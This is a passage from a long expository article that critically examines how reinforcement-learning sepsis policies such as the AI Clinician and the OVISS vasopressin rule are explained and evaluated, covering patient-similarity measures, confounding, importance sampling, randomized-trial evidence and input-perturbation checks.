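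Suppose the 48 features are independent and normally distributed, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For two randomly chosen patients, the squared difference in any one feature averages 2. The 46 features other than pressure and lactate therefore add 92 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 across pairs. A difference of two standard deviations in both pressure and lactate adds only 8. A slightly closer match on the other features, such as magnesium and chloride, easily offsets that, so the list of neighbours may include patients with quite different pressure and lactate.

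Real features are correlated, which weakens this effect but also makes the distance count some information more than once. If mean, systolic and diastolic pressure are all in the table, blood pressure counts roughly three times. In a forest, by contrast, the three columns share the importance of blood pressure.

The simplest remedy is to compare patients on a few features that doctors consider relevant to the dose. Another is to weight the features. *VISTA Architect* (2026), a system for meetings where specialists discuss cancer treatment, has explicit weights for different kinds of similarity, so the same records can be used for different searches. For dosing, adjustable weights would let a doctor check whether giving lactate more weight selects neighbours who received different doses.

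Analysts can also take the distance weights from a random forest, as in *CogCBR*, which screens people's gait for signs of neurodegenerative disease. The more important a feature is to the forest, the more it counts in the distance. This connects the two methods of explanation, but it also means that faults in the feature ranking affect the choice of neighbours. For instance, if impurity importance overrates body weight because it has many possible thresholds, the software will give too much priority to patients of similar body weight.

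Zhang and colleagues combined several of these remedies. They started with 123 variables and trained a random forest to predict clinicians' treatments. They kept the 20 most important features and added others that clinicians considered relevant. Then they learned a weight for each feature by training a second model to predict the treatments from similar patients, so features that help predict what clinicians do count for more. The team repeated the process several times, because clinicians who reviewed the resulting groups could point out what was missing.

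### Distances taken from a model

Another way to avoid choosing weights by hand is to use a trained network. For each patient, one of the network's layers produces a list of numbers, and the software can compare these lists instead of the original measurements. Two patients are then close if the network processes them similarly.

What similarity between patients means here depends on how the network was trained. Peng and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct the measurements from the 128 numbers, so it had to retain information even if that information was irrelevant to the dose. A network trained to recommend doses would tend to place patients close together when it recommends similar doses for them. Neighbours found with such a network can show a doctor which patients the policy treats as alike, and may reveal that it fails to distinguish two different conditions. They are weaker evidence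 that the dose suits the patient, because they were selected using the model being checked.

*Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) illustrates the risk of confusion with sepsis and septic shock, which are closely related but carry very different risks of death. For predicting death and readmission, neighbours that shared exactly the same recorded medical concepts in their last two visits worked better than neighbours chosen using a network's summary of the whole history. Peng and colleagues found the history helpful, but they were choosing treatments within one stay, so the two results don't really conflict. They suggest comparing several distance measures for each new task.

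A random forest can supply a distance as well. The similarity of two windows is the share of the $B$ trees in which they end up in the same final group, or leaf:

$$\text{similarity}(x,x')=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{leaf}_b(x)=\text{leaf}_b(x')\bigr]$$

Suppose a forest has 100 trees with one split each, 70 at a pressure of 65 and 30 at a lactate of 3.5. The patient with a pressure of 58 and a lactate of 4.0 shares a leaf with A in all 100 trees, with B in 70 and with C in 30, so A and B are the nearest. If 30 trees split on pressure and 70 on lactate, A and C are the nearest. How much lactate counts now depends on the forest's splits, whereas previously the analyst set its weight.

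Patients who fall in the same leaves can still differ in ways that no tree splits on. In these 100 trees, someone with a pressure of 35 and a lactate of 9 would match the patient as perfectly as A does, although a doctor would see a much more severe emergency. Larger trees reduce this problem. The neighbours may also depend on whether the forest learned to predict the clinicians' treatments or the policy's, because the two forests may split on different measurements.

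### Measurements that nobody took

Most distances require a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in missing values before comparing patients. Suppose patient B's lactate was really 3.0 but nobody measured it, and the software filled in 4.0. If lactate differences count four times as much, the filled-in value reduces B's distance from 2.02 to 0.30. B then becomes the closest neighbour, even though the distance was designed to find patients with similar lactate and B is the only patient whose lactate is unknown.

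This can happen on a large scale when the software fills gaps with typical values or values from similar records. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) say in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* that filled-in values may have made patients and treatments in their sepsis data look more consistent than they were.

Peng and colleagues excluded patients with missing values, which avoids the problem but may leave out patients whom doctors monitored less closely. Zhang and colleagues carried the last reading forward and added columns that record whether staff had taken the measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at any time during the stay. With these columns, a fresh lactate reading and an old one are not a perfect match, even if the values are equal. Whatever the method, the display should mark filled-in values so that a doctor can disregard a match that depends on them.

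If the distance between patients includes the dose that clinicians gave in the window itself, the nearest neighbours will mostly be patients who received that dose, which makes agreement too easy. Earlier doses can be included because a doctor would know them when deciding. The other measurements should also come from before the decision, or the search will match patients partly on the effects of treatment.

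### The AI Clinician's clusters as similar patients

The AI Clinician's 750 clusters are ready-made groups of similar patients. The policy computes its recommendation from the windows in a cluster, so those windows are neighbours that it used. It also used windows from other clusters, because the value of a treatment depends partly on what happened in the clusters that patients moved to next.

Unlike a list of nearest neighbours, a cluster need not be centred on the present patient. Suppose blood pressure were the only feature and two clusters had their centres at 50 and 70, which puts the border at 60. A patient with a pressure of 59 would share a cluster with someone at 45 but not with someone at 61. For patients near a border, an analyst could show both the cluster, to explain where the dose came from, and the nearest windows, to check the dose against practice.

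Here, the support for the recommended treatment $\pi(s)$ is its share of the windows in cluster $s$:

$$\text{support}(s)=\frac{C(s,\pi(s))}{C(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the number of windows in the cluster and $C(s,\pi(s))$ the number with that treatment. In the 237 clusters where Komorowski and colleagues did not find support above 5 per cent, clinicians chose something else at least 19 times out of 20. In a cluster of the median size, 226 windows, this means that they gave the recommended treatment at most eleven times. The policy excludes treatments with about five examples or fewer, so recommendations in such a cluster rest on roughly six to eleven windows, possibly from even fewer patients.

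Komorowski and colleagues describe the other 513 clusters as "over 2/3 of the time", but clusters vary in size, so the 237 clusters could account for more or less than a third of windows. The number of windows with low support would be more useful to a hospital, because it would show how often doctors could expect an unusual recommendation.

Low support can also mean two different things. If 5 per cent of a cluster's windows have the recommended treatment and 80 per cent have another one, the policy departs from a near consensus. If 5 per cent have the recommended treatment but no treatment exceeds 9 per cent, there is hardly a usual practice to depart from. Support also counts only exact matches on both drugs, so a clinician who gave the recommended fluid level and slightly more vasopressor counts as disagreeing, just like one who gave neither drug. Showing the shares of all 25 treatments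 for the patient's cluster would make these cases easy to tell apart.

### Ten patients to stand for all the others

In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) reduced the comparison to ten real patients from the Boston database, called prototypes. They wanted an estimate of the clinicians' policy that doctors could check. They noted that matching patients directly on many features often introduces bias or is hard to interpret.

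Their neural network turns each patient's history into a point and learns where to place ten prototypes among these points. At intervals during training, it moves each prototype to the closest real history, so that a doctor can look up an actual patient. A penalty keeps the prototypes from crowding together. To predict what clinicians would do for a patient with history $h$, the model computes

$$\hat p(a\mid h)=\text{softmax}\bigl(B\,S(h)+c\bigr)_a$$

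where $S(h)$ lists the patient's similarity to each prototype, $B$ and $c$ are learned numbers, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A positive entry in $B$ means that resembling a certain prototype makes a certain treatment more likely. Only the two most similar prototypes count in each prediction, so a doctor needs to look at only two past patients to see what the prediction was based on.

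This simplicity reduces accuracy somewhat. The model predicted the clinicians' exact treatment 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a random forest and for a similar network without prototypes. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, was right 38 per cent of the time. Raising the number of prototypes from 10 to 50 or 100 made little difference.

Matsson and Johansson then compared a replica of the AI Clinician with the clinicians' policy at each prototype. The seventh prototype is a relatively healthy patient who received low doses throughout. Clinicians usually give such patients neither fluid nor vasopressor, while the AI Clinician recommends a small amount of fluid. For the sixth and ninth prototypes, it recommends a moderate amount of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, a combination that, according to the model, clinicians never gave in such cases.

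This seems to contradict the rule that the AI Clinician may recommend only treatments that clinicians had given several times in the same cluster. The discrepancy could come from how the two models group patients. The AI Clinician uses 48 variables from one time window, while the prototype model uses fewer variables but the patient's whole history. A treatment may therefore have some support among similar patients under one definition of similarity and none under another, so a support figure should always be reported with the definition used.

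The prototypes explain the model of the clinicians' policy because that model uses them. The AI Clinician doesn't use them, so they serve only as a comparison for its recommendations. Prototypes are also less specific than nearest neighbours, since ten patients represent thousands, and a new patient may not closely resemble any of the ten.

### Similar patients whom doctors treated differently

Neighbours are most informative about a difficult decision when their doctors made different choices. Zhang and colleagues built their method around such cases. From 15,653 intensive-care stays at the Boston hospital, they took the hourly windows with a mean arterial pressure below 65, which gave 102,844 windows for training. Each window had one of four treatments: fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The method doesn't recommend doses, partly because the data didn't support doing so.

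The researchers counted a treatment as an option for a patient if at least 20 sufficiently similar patients had received it. They called a time window a decision point if the patient had two or more options, then grouped similar decision points together. They split a group further if the average of any feature differed by more than one standard deviation between patients who received different treatments, because the patients' conditions might explain the different treatments. This left 19 groups in which doctors had treated apparently similar patients differently.

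The learned policy recommends treatments only in these groups and follows usual practice elsewhere, so its recommendations always have some support. Doctors can also review all 19 groups, which they couldn't do with 102,844 windows. In the sixth group, for example, patients had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and were breathing a high concentration of oxygen. Clinicians tended to give either more vasopressor alone or more vasopressor with fluid, and the policy recommended the combination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have held back fluid to keep it out of the patients' lungs, and recommend looking into similar cases.

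Within a group, patients who received different treatments can still differ by almost one standard deviation in average blood pressure or lactate, and they may differ more in factors the database doesn't record.

Doctors probably differ more in how they dose fluids than in how they dose vasopressors. Park and colleagues trained a model on hourly data from 33,779 patients in two databases to predict clinicians' doses over the next six hours. The predictions correlated weakly with the real doses, especially several hours ahead, and fluids were markedly harder to predict. This may be because fluid doses depend more on the individual doctor. But vasopressor doses are also easier to predict because so many are zero, and the model had trouble with the wide range of fluid volumes. A list of similar patients may therefore show a wide range of fluid volumes, and there would be little reason to call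 a recommendation in the middle of that range the standard dose.

Knowing which treatment similar patients received doesn't explain why their doctors chose it. Zhang and colleagues looked for reasons in the progress notes of 50 patients whose doctors had chosen a different treatment from the policy's. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no rationale for the specific treatment.

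## What follows when the policy and the clinicians treat similar patients differently?

When a policy recommends one dose and similar patients received another, the difference alone doesn't show which dose is better. It can arise for at least four reasons:

- The policy found a better dose.
- The clinicians knew something that isn't in the record.
- The patients only seem alike, because the comparison leaves out a recorded difference or gives it too little weight.
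- The policy is wrong, perhaps because its dose rests on a few lucky recoveries, a badly chosen reward or measurements taken after the treatment.

More than one of these may apply to the same patient. Choosing between them by counting how many past patients died on each dose can easily give the wrong answer.

### One hundred patients who look alike

Suppose that 100 past patients had the same recorded measurements, but 50 were mildly ill and 50 were severely ill. Clinicians could see who was severely ill, perhaps from mottled skin or confusion, but nobody entered it in the database. The clinicians gave the mildly ill patients a low dose, and 5 died (10 per cent). They gave the severely ill patients a high dose, and 20 died (40 per cent).

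Suppose also that the dose has no effect on survival. Low dosing still looks protective, because 10 per cent of patients died on the low dose and 40 per cent on the high one. A policy learned from these records would recommend the low dose for everyone. Its developers would expect mortality to fall from 25 to 10 per cent, but it would stay at 25 per cent.

The policy could also do harm. If the high dose helps severely ill patients, perhaps 60 per cent of them would have died on the low dose. Giving everyone the low dose would then lead to 35 deaths instead of 25. The records would be the same whether the high dose was useless or lifesaving, so they cannot show which is true.

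If the database records severity but the policy's clusters mix mildly and severely ill patients, the arithmetic is the same, but the problem is easier to fix because the analyst can compare patients of similar severity.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the records contained little evidence that withholding treatment was harmful. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) adds that rewards that penalize high SOFA scores make this worse, because aggressive treatment then appears in the data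 mostly alongside low rewards.

Policies can also recommend more treatment than clinicians gave. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given them about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The difference remained when the researchers changed the learning algorithm and the training scheme, so it probably wasn't specific to one method. A likely explanation is that doctors and families had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment for some of these patients. A policy that has only vital signs and laboratory values can't take such a decision into account, so in those cases the difference isn't evidence that the doctors gave too little.

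### Lowest mortality where the doses matched

Komorowski and colleagues used deaths among past patients to support the AI Clinician. In the test database, patients received close to the recommended dose of vasopressors 58 per cent of the time and of fluids 36 per cent of the time. "Close" meant within 10 per cent of the recommended dose or within a fixed margin (0.02 µg per kg per minute for vasopressors, 10 mL per hour for fluids). They then averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay. Mortality was lowest where this gap was smallest, and it rose as patients received more or less than the policy recommended.

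This pattern is weaker evidence for the policy than it looks, because a policy of never giving any drug can produce a similar one. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients who received no vasopressor died, 25 per cent of those on a low dose and 45 per cent of those on a high dose, only because sicker patients received more. Mortality would be lowest among patients whose treatment matched the no-treatment policy and would rise the further doctors went above its recommended dose of zero, but this would not show that patients in shock should go without treatment.

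A no-treatment policy can't reproduce the other half of the curve, where patients received less than recommended, because no patient can receive less than a recommended dose of zero. Severity of illness may explain that half just as simply. If the AI Clinician recommends high vasopressor doses mostly in clusters of severely ill patients, then the patients who received far less than it recommended were mostly severely ill too.

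The published figures suggest that most of the matches involve patients without vasopressors. In the test database, clinicians gave a vasopressor in 17 per cent of windows and the AI Clinician recommended one in 30 per cent, so both chose none in at least 53 per cent (100 − 17 − 30). They agreed on vasopressors in 58 per cent of windows, so more than nine tenths of that agreement comes from windows in which neither would give the drug. The low mortality among matching patients may therefore mostly reflect the fact that people who don't need vasopressors tend to survive.

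### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from records of patients treated under a different policy. For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which counts patients more heavily the more their treatment resembles what the policy would have given. The weight of patient $i$ and the estimated value of the policy are

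$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ the clinicians' policy and $R_i$ the patient's total reward. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, any patient who received a different one, even once, has a weight of zero.

We can try this on the 100 patients, using deaths in place of rewards. The policy recommends the low dose for everyone. Clinicians gave it to half of these seemingly identical patients, so each patient on the low dose has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each patient on the high dose has a weight of zero. The estimated mortality is 10 per cent, which is as wrong as the raw comparison.

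Recording severity doesn't help if clinicians always gave severely ill patients the high dose, because all the weight still falls on mildly ill patients. The method needs some severely ill patients who received the low dose. Suppose that the dose has no effect and that clinicians made exceptions:

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 40 patients, 4 deaths | 10 patients, 1 death |
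| Severely ill | 10 patients, 4 deaths | 40 patients, 16 deaths |

The raw mortality is 16 per cent on the low dose and 34 per cent on the high dose. With severity recorded, a mildly ill patient on the low dose has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a severely ill one a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is

$$\frac{4\times1.25+4\times5}{40\times1.25+10\times5}=\frac{25}{100}=25\%$$

which is correct. However, ten patients now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would give about the same precision:

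$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is 32.

Evaluating a policy is harder over a whole stay than for a single decision, because the ratios multiply and few patients match the policy throughout. If clinicians had an even chance of choosing the recommended treatment in each of 14 windows, one patient in 16,384 would match in all of them, or about five of the 79,073 in the test database. Real agreement is less random, because a stable patient often gets the same treatment for days, but the patients who match will then tend to be the stable ones.

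*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a registry of stroke patients to evaluate learned policies for drugs that prevent blood clots. For one policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. The largest weight was almost a quadrillion.

An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. If nobody had recorded severity for the patients in the table, the effective sample size would be 50, but the estimate would be 16 per cent, 9 percentage points too low. With severity recorded, the effective sample size is only 32, but the estimate is correct. A low value indicates that the estimate is imprecise, but confounding doesn't lower the value.

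Comparing two evaluation methods has the same limitation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the policy's total reward, with a method that uses importance weights. The two tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either estimate alone. In the stroke study, the two estimates differed by 0.055, well above the permitted 0.02, until the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. For the first 100 patients, though, both methods would estimate 10 per cent, because both lack the missing information about severity.

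Gottesman and colleagues tried four importance-sampling methods on a policy much like the AI Clinician. They randomly split the data 50 times and learned a new policy each time. When the weights weren't normalized, the estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. With the steadiest method, the learned policy seemed better than the clinicians', and more clearly so than a random policy or one that gave no treatment. But this method relies partly on an optimistic model of the patients. The apparent advantage disappeared with a method that doesn't use such a model.

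*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports similar instability across more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the reward and the evaluation method, and random policies sometimes outperformed learned ones.

Converting a policy's estimated value into mortality helps to check whether the estimate is believable. Gottesman and colleagues discounted later rewards more steeply in their experiment than was done for the AI Clinician, so a value of 30 corresponded to the actual mortality of 21 per cent, and a value of about 50 meant that nobody died. A simulation-based estimate of the learned policy's value was 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care much sooner.

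The same conversion from value to mortality casts doubt on the AI Clinician's main result. Its median estimated value in the test database was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. If a record lasts about 14 windows, the discount factor of 0.99 reduces the final reward to 87 per cent of its full size. The clinicians' value then corresponds to a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent observed, and the AI Clinician's to between 1 and 2 per cent. The calculation is rough because stays differ in length, but better dosing of fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to prevent nine deaths in ten.

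### The dispute over giving no drugs

Komorowski and colleagues included two simple policies for comparison in their 2018 paper, one that picked treatments at random and one that never gave either drug. Jeter and colleagues noticed that the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. They asked how leaving patients with sepsis untreated could be better on average, and suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

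Part of their explanation concerns patients who die despite good care. These deaths count against the clinicians' policy but hardly count against a learned policy that would have treated the patients differently, because the evaluation gives their records little or no weight. A policy can therefore improve its score by differing from clinicians in difficult cases, whether or not its own treatment would have worked.

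Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug when it evaluates the zero-drug policy, so only the healthiest patients remain. If the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They also pointed out that the clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI Clinician is, but has the lowest value of the three.

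Their account of the zero-drug result is surely right, but it weakens their own evidence. If the method can rate a dangerous policy above the clinicians', such a rating isn't enough to show that a policy is good. The clinicians' low value isn't evidence against the bias, because their policy matches every patient's treatment by definition, so every patient counts equally. A policy can also benefit from the bias without recommending "no drug" everywhere, as long as the patients with the most weight are healthier than the others. This is quite possible when most of the agreement on vasopressors concerns patients who didn't receive any.

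The way the team chose its model may add to the problem. They picked one of the 500 models by its estimated value, so any bias that raised the estimates would also have influenced the choice. Testing on a second database protects against picking a model that scored well in the first by chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects both databases.

The disagreement over one patient is harder to resolve. This patient's blood pressure stayed low while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy had learned to avoid treating very sick patients. Komorowski and colleagues suspected an unrecorded circumstance and suggested that the patient may not have belonged in the data. They also noted that earlier randomized trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, so treating the low pressure might not have helped.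 One chart isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the patient's notes would be worth reading.

### When should doctors add vasopressin?

In a more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) took more precautions against confounding. They asked when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients in septic shock already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommends each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait.

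| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were lower when the clinicians' decision in a given hour matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The adjustment gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition. The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower (odds ratio 0.47), but those of needing a ventilator were unchanged.

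Few patients were treated exactly as the rule recommended. In 2,362 patients, clinicians started vasopressin and the rule also recommended starting it, but the two chose the same hour in only 338 (14 per cent). The odds ratio therefore describes hour-by-hour agreement and doesn't come from a large group of patients whose doctors followed the rule throughout.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result away. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, 0.90, and inverts it to get 1.11. The E-value is then

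$$1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46$$

So a factor that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death by the same factor could account for the whole association. The paper describes a factor that raises both, but that would make the rule look worse. By the same formula, a strength of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

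A factor that strong is easy to imagine. For example, the database didn't include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons drained an abscess, and both could influence treatment and survival. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the study, also lists heart ultrasound, the response to fluids and changes within the hour as information that doctors use and the model lacked.

The researchers also ran tests that should show no effect. One checked whether agreement with the rule was related to death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no clear relation. This makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but the test can hardly detect confounding by severity, because how ill patients are doesn't affect whether they die in an odd or even hour. A more informative test replaced the rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after the onset of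 shock. This showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which makes it less likely that early vasopressin is simply a marker of attentive care.

Other checks weakened the result. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1. With two-hour windows, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant. The Bottom Line calculates that under the original reward, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. It also objects that the learning method could recommend vasopressin in conditions where no clinician had started it.

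### What the vasopressin trials found

Unlike most learned policies, the OVISS rule concerns a drug that researchers have tested in randomized trials. These trials assign treatments at random, so unrecorded factors tend to balance out between the groups.

According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, the VASST trial assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with low-dose vasopressin and found no survival benefit overall. Among less severely ill patients, who needed less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute, 35.8 per cent died within 90 days with vasopressin and 46.1 per cent without it. For a 75-kilogram patient, 15 µg per minute is 0.20 µg per kilogram per minute, the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. The subgroup result fits the idea that doctors start vasopressin too late, but it may be due to chance, since the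 trial found no overall benefit.

Results were less encouraging in another trial, VANISH, where vasopressin didn't reduce overall mortality either. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that VANISH started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16. That is earlier than the rule typically starts it. Neither trial tested a rule that chooses a different moment for each patient, so they don't refute OVISS.

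Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, cites this figure and concludes that the benefit in OVISS is larger than expected and should be interpreted with caution. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The observational result is best read as a good reason to test earlier, individually timed vasopressin in a trial.

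### Checking individual cases

Between a statistical estimate and a trial, doctors can examine the patients on whom the estimate depends. Gottesman, Futoma and others described one way to choose these patients in 2020, in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. A transition is one step in a patient's record, consisting of a condition, a treatment and what came next. The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the policy's estimated value when the analyst leaves it out:

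$$I_j=\hat V-\hat V_{-j}$$

Doctors then review the most influential transitions. They may find a mistyped blood pressure, a patient who doesn't belong in the comparison, or an ordinary case.

Suppose that clinicians gave a treatment in six windows, each the last in its patient's record, and that five of the six patients survived. The treatment's value is 67. Without the patient who died, it would be 100, so it matters a great deal whether that death is recorded correctly. If 180 of 200 patients had survived on another treatment, leaving out any one of them would change its value of 80 by less than 1. Readers should consider the number of patients as well as the influence of each one. If all six patients had survived, leaving out any one of them would not change the value of 100, but six patients are still very few.

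Measuring each patient's influence can't reveal confounding that affects many patients a little. Among the 100 similar patients, leaving out any one changes the mortality on the low dose by less than two percentage points, so no single record looks suspicious even though the conclusion is wrong.

The other check examines what the model predicts will happen after the recommended dose. Ji, Oberst and colleagues proposed it in *Trajectory Inspection*, also in 2020. They looked for patients for whom a sepsis model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. They then simulated each patient's illness under the learned policy and placed the result beside the real hospital course for clinicians to compare.

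This revealed several faults. The model was biased towards discharge and sometimes predicted that patients would go home without first coming off vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The policy also tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them, so a handful of good outcomes could make such a dose look best. The simulated recovery shows that the reason for the recommendation is unrealistic. A doctor who saw only the recommendation might have thought it bold but defensible.

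Comparing averages wouldn't have exposed these faults, because a model can reproduce the average results of usual care and still be wrong about what would happen under treatments that clinicians rarely chose. A learned policy differs from clinicians in choosing those treatments. The averages matched closely when Komorowski and colleagues, in their reply to critics, simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Mortality was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average length of the records matched almost as well.

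### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| The policy found a better dose | Fewer deaths with the policy's dose in a randomized trial |
| Clinicians knew something unrecorded | Reasons that doctors note at the time of the decision, before they know the outcome |
| The patients aren't really alike | The difference shrinks when the comparison includes more of the recorded measurements or the patients' earlier course |
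| The policy is wrong | The dose changes when the analyst refits the policy, or depends on a few faulty records or an implausible prediction |

Refitting the policy is the easiest of these checks. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 100 clusters, then repeated the process four times with different random starts. On average, the new policies gave the same recommendation as the original in only 26 per cent of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent. When refitting changes the recommendations this often, there's little point in looking for a clinical insight behind the policy's differences from doctors.

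It also helps to check which treatments the policy could choose from, because a missing option can lead it to differ from clinicians. In another experiment by the same group, a policy that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did. This difference disappeared when the policy could also give fluids and vasopressors. The first policy had identified patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The OVISS rule is similarly limited because it can't adjust norepinephrine or fluids instead of adding vasopressin.

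Only a trial can show directly whether the policy's dose is better, and it will need far fewer patients if it enrols only those for whom the policy and the clinicians disagree. Suppose the policy's dose would lower mortality from 25 to 20 per cent in such patients. A trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If half the patients would have received the same treatment in either group, the average difference would shrink to 2.5 percentage points, and each group would need about 4,500 patients.

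Doctors will agree to such a trial only if they consider both doses acceptable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a model to flag cases with at least four plausible treatments, or with plausible treatments at least two dose levels apart. The study used these flags to define subgroups for comparing the policy's estimated value with the clinicians', but researchers could also use them to choose which patients to randomize.

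Before each assignment, the doctor could write down the dose they would have chosen and why. If patients did worse on the policy's dose mainly when the doctor had noted a reason missing from the database, such as bleeding or a decision to limit treatment, this would suggest that doctors were using information the policy lacked. If patients did worse regardless of the doctor's reasons, the problem would more likely be the policy itself. Average mortality alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

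Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials of the OVISS rule before anyone uses it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. If they introduce it without randomizing patients or hospitals, doctors will still decide when to follow it, and patients whose doctors follow it may again differ from the others in ways that nobody records.

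## Can the reasons for one patient's dose be read from the policy itself?

The reasons for a patient's dose can be partly read from the policy. Anyone who can run the policy can enter altered measurements for a patient and record when the recommended dose changes, which shows what the dose depends on. Researchers have also estimated how much each input contributed to a dose, examined the internal values of neural networks, and built policies simple enough to read.

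### Changing one input at a time

Take a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58 and a lactate of 4.0, and an invented policy that recommends these vasopressor doses (in µg per kg per minute):

| | Lactate 2 or below | Lactate above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 65 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pressure 65 or above | 0 | 0.04 |

The recommended dose is 0.20. If the analyst raises only the pressure, the dose stays at 0.20 up to a pressure of 64 and drops to 0.04 at 65. If the analyst lowers only the lactate, the dose drops to 0.10 when the lactate reaches 2.0. So low pressure and high lactate both raise this patient's dose, and the doctor can see how much either would have to change to alter it. A random forest's feature ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the dose, or how much the feature would have to change to alter it.

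Recording the dose over the whole range is better than stopping at the first change. With a policy like the AI Clinician, a steady rise in pressure can move the window through several clusters, so the dose may fall and then rise again.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose another policy recommends 0.20 whenever the pressure is below 65 or the lactate is above 2, and nothing otherwise. This patient meets both conditions, so changing either measurement alone leaves the dose at 0.20, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The analyst can change two inputs together, but 48 inputs form 1,128 pairs, and a dose may depend on three or more inputs.

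Changing one input, like shuffling a column, often produces impossible patients, such as one whose mean pressure is above the systolic pressure. The SOFA score depends partly on mean pressure, so it should change when mean pressure does. Analysts can reduce the problem by changing linked inputs together, but they then learn about blood pressure as a whole rather than one column.

Even if a test changes blood pressure to a possible value, the policy may recommend something different when a real patient's blood pressure recovers, because urine output and lactate usually change as well.

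### Dividing the dose among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players and the dose is the payoff. The value of input $i$ is

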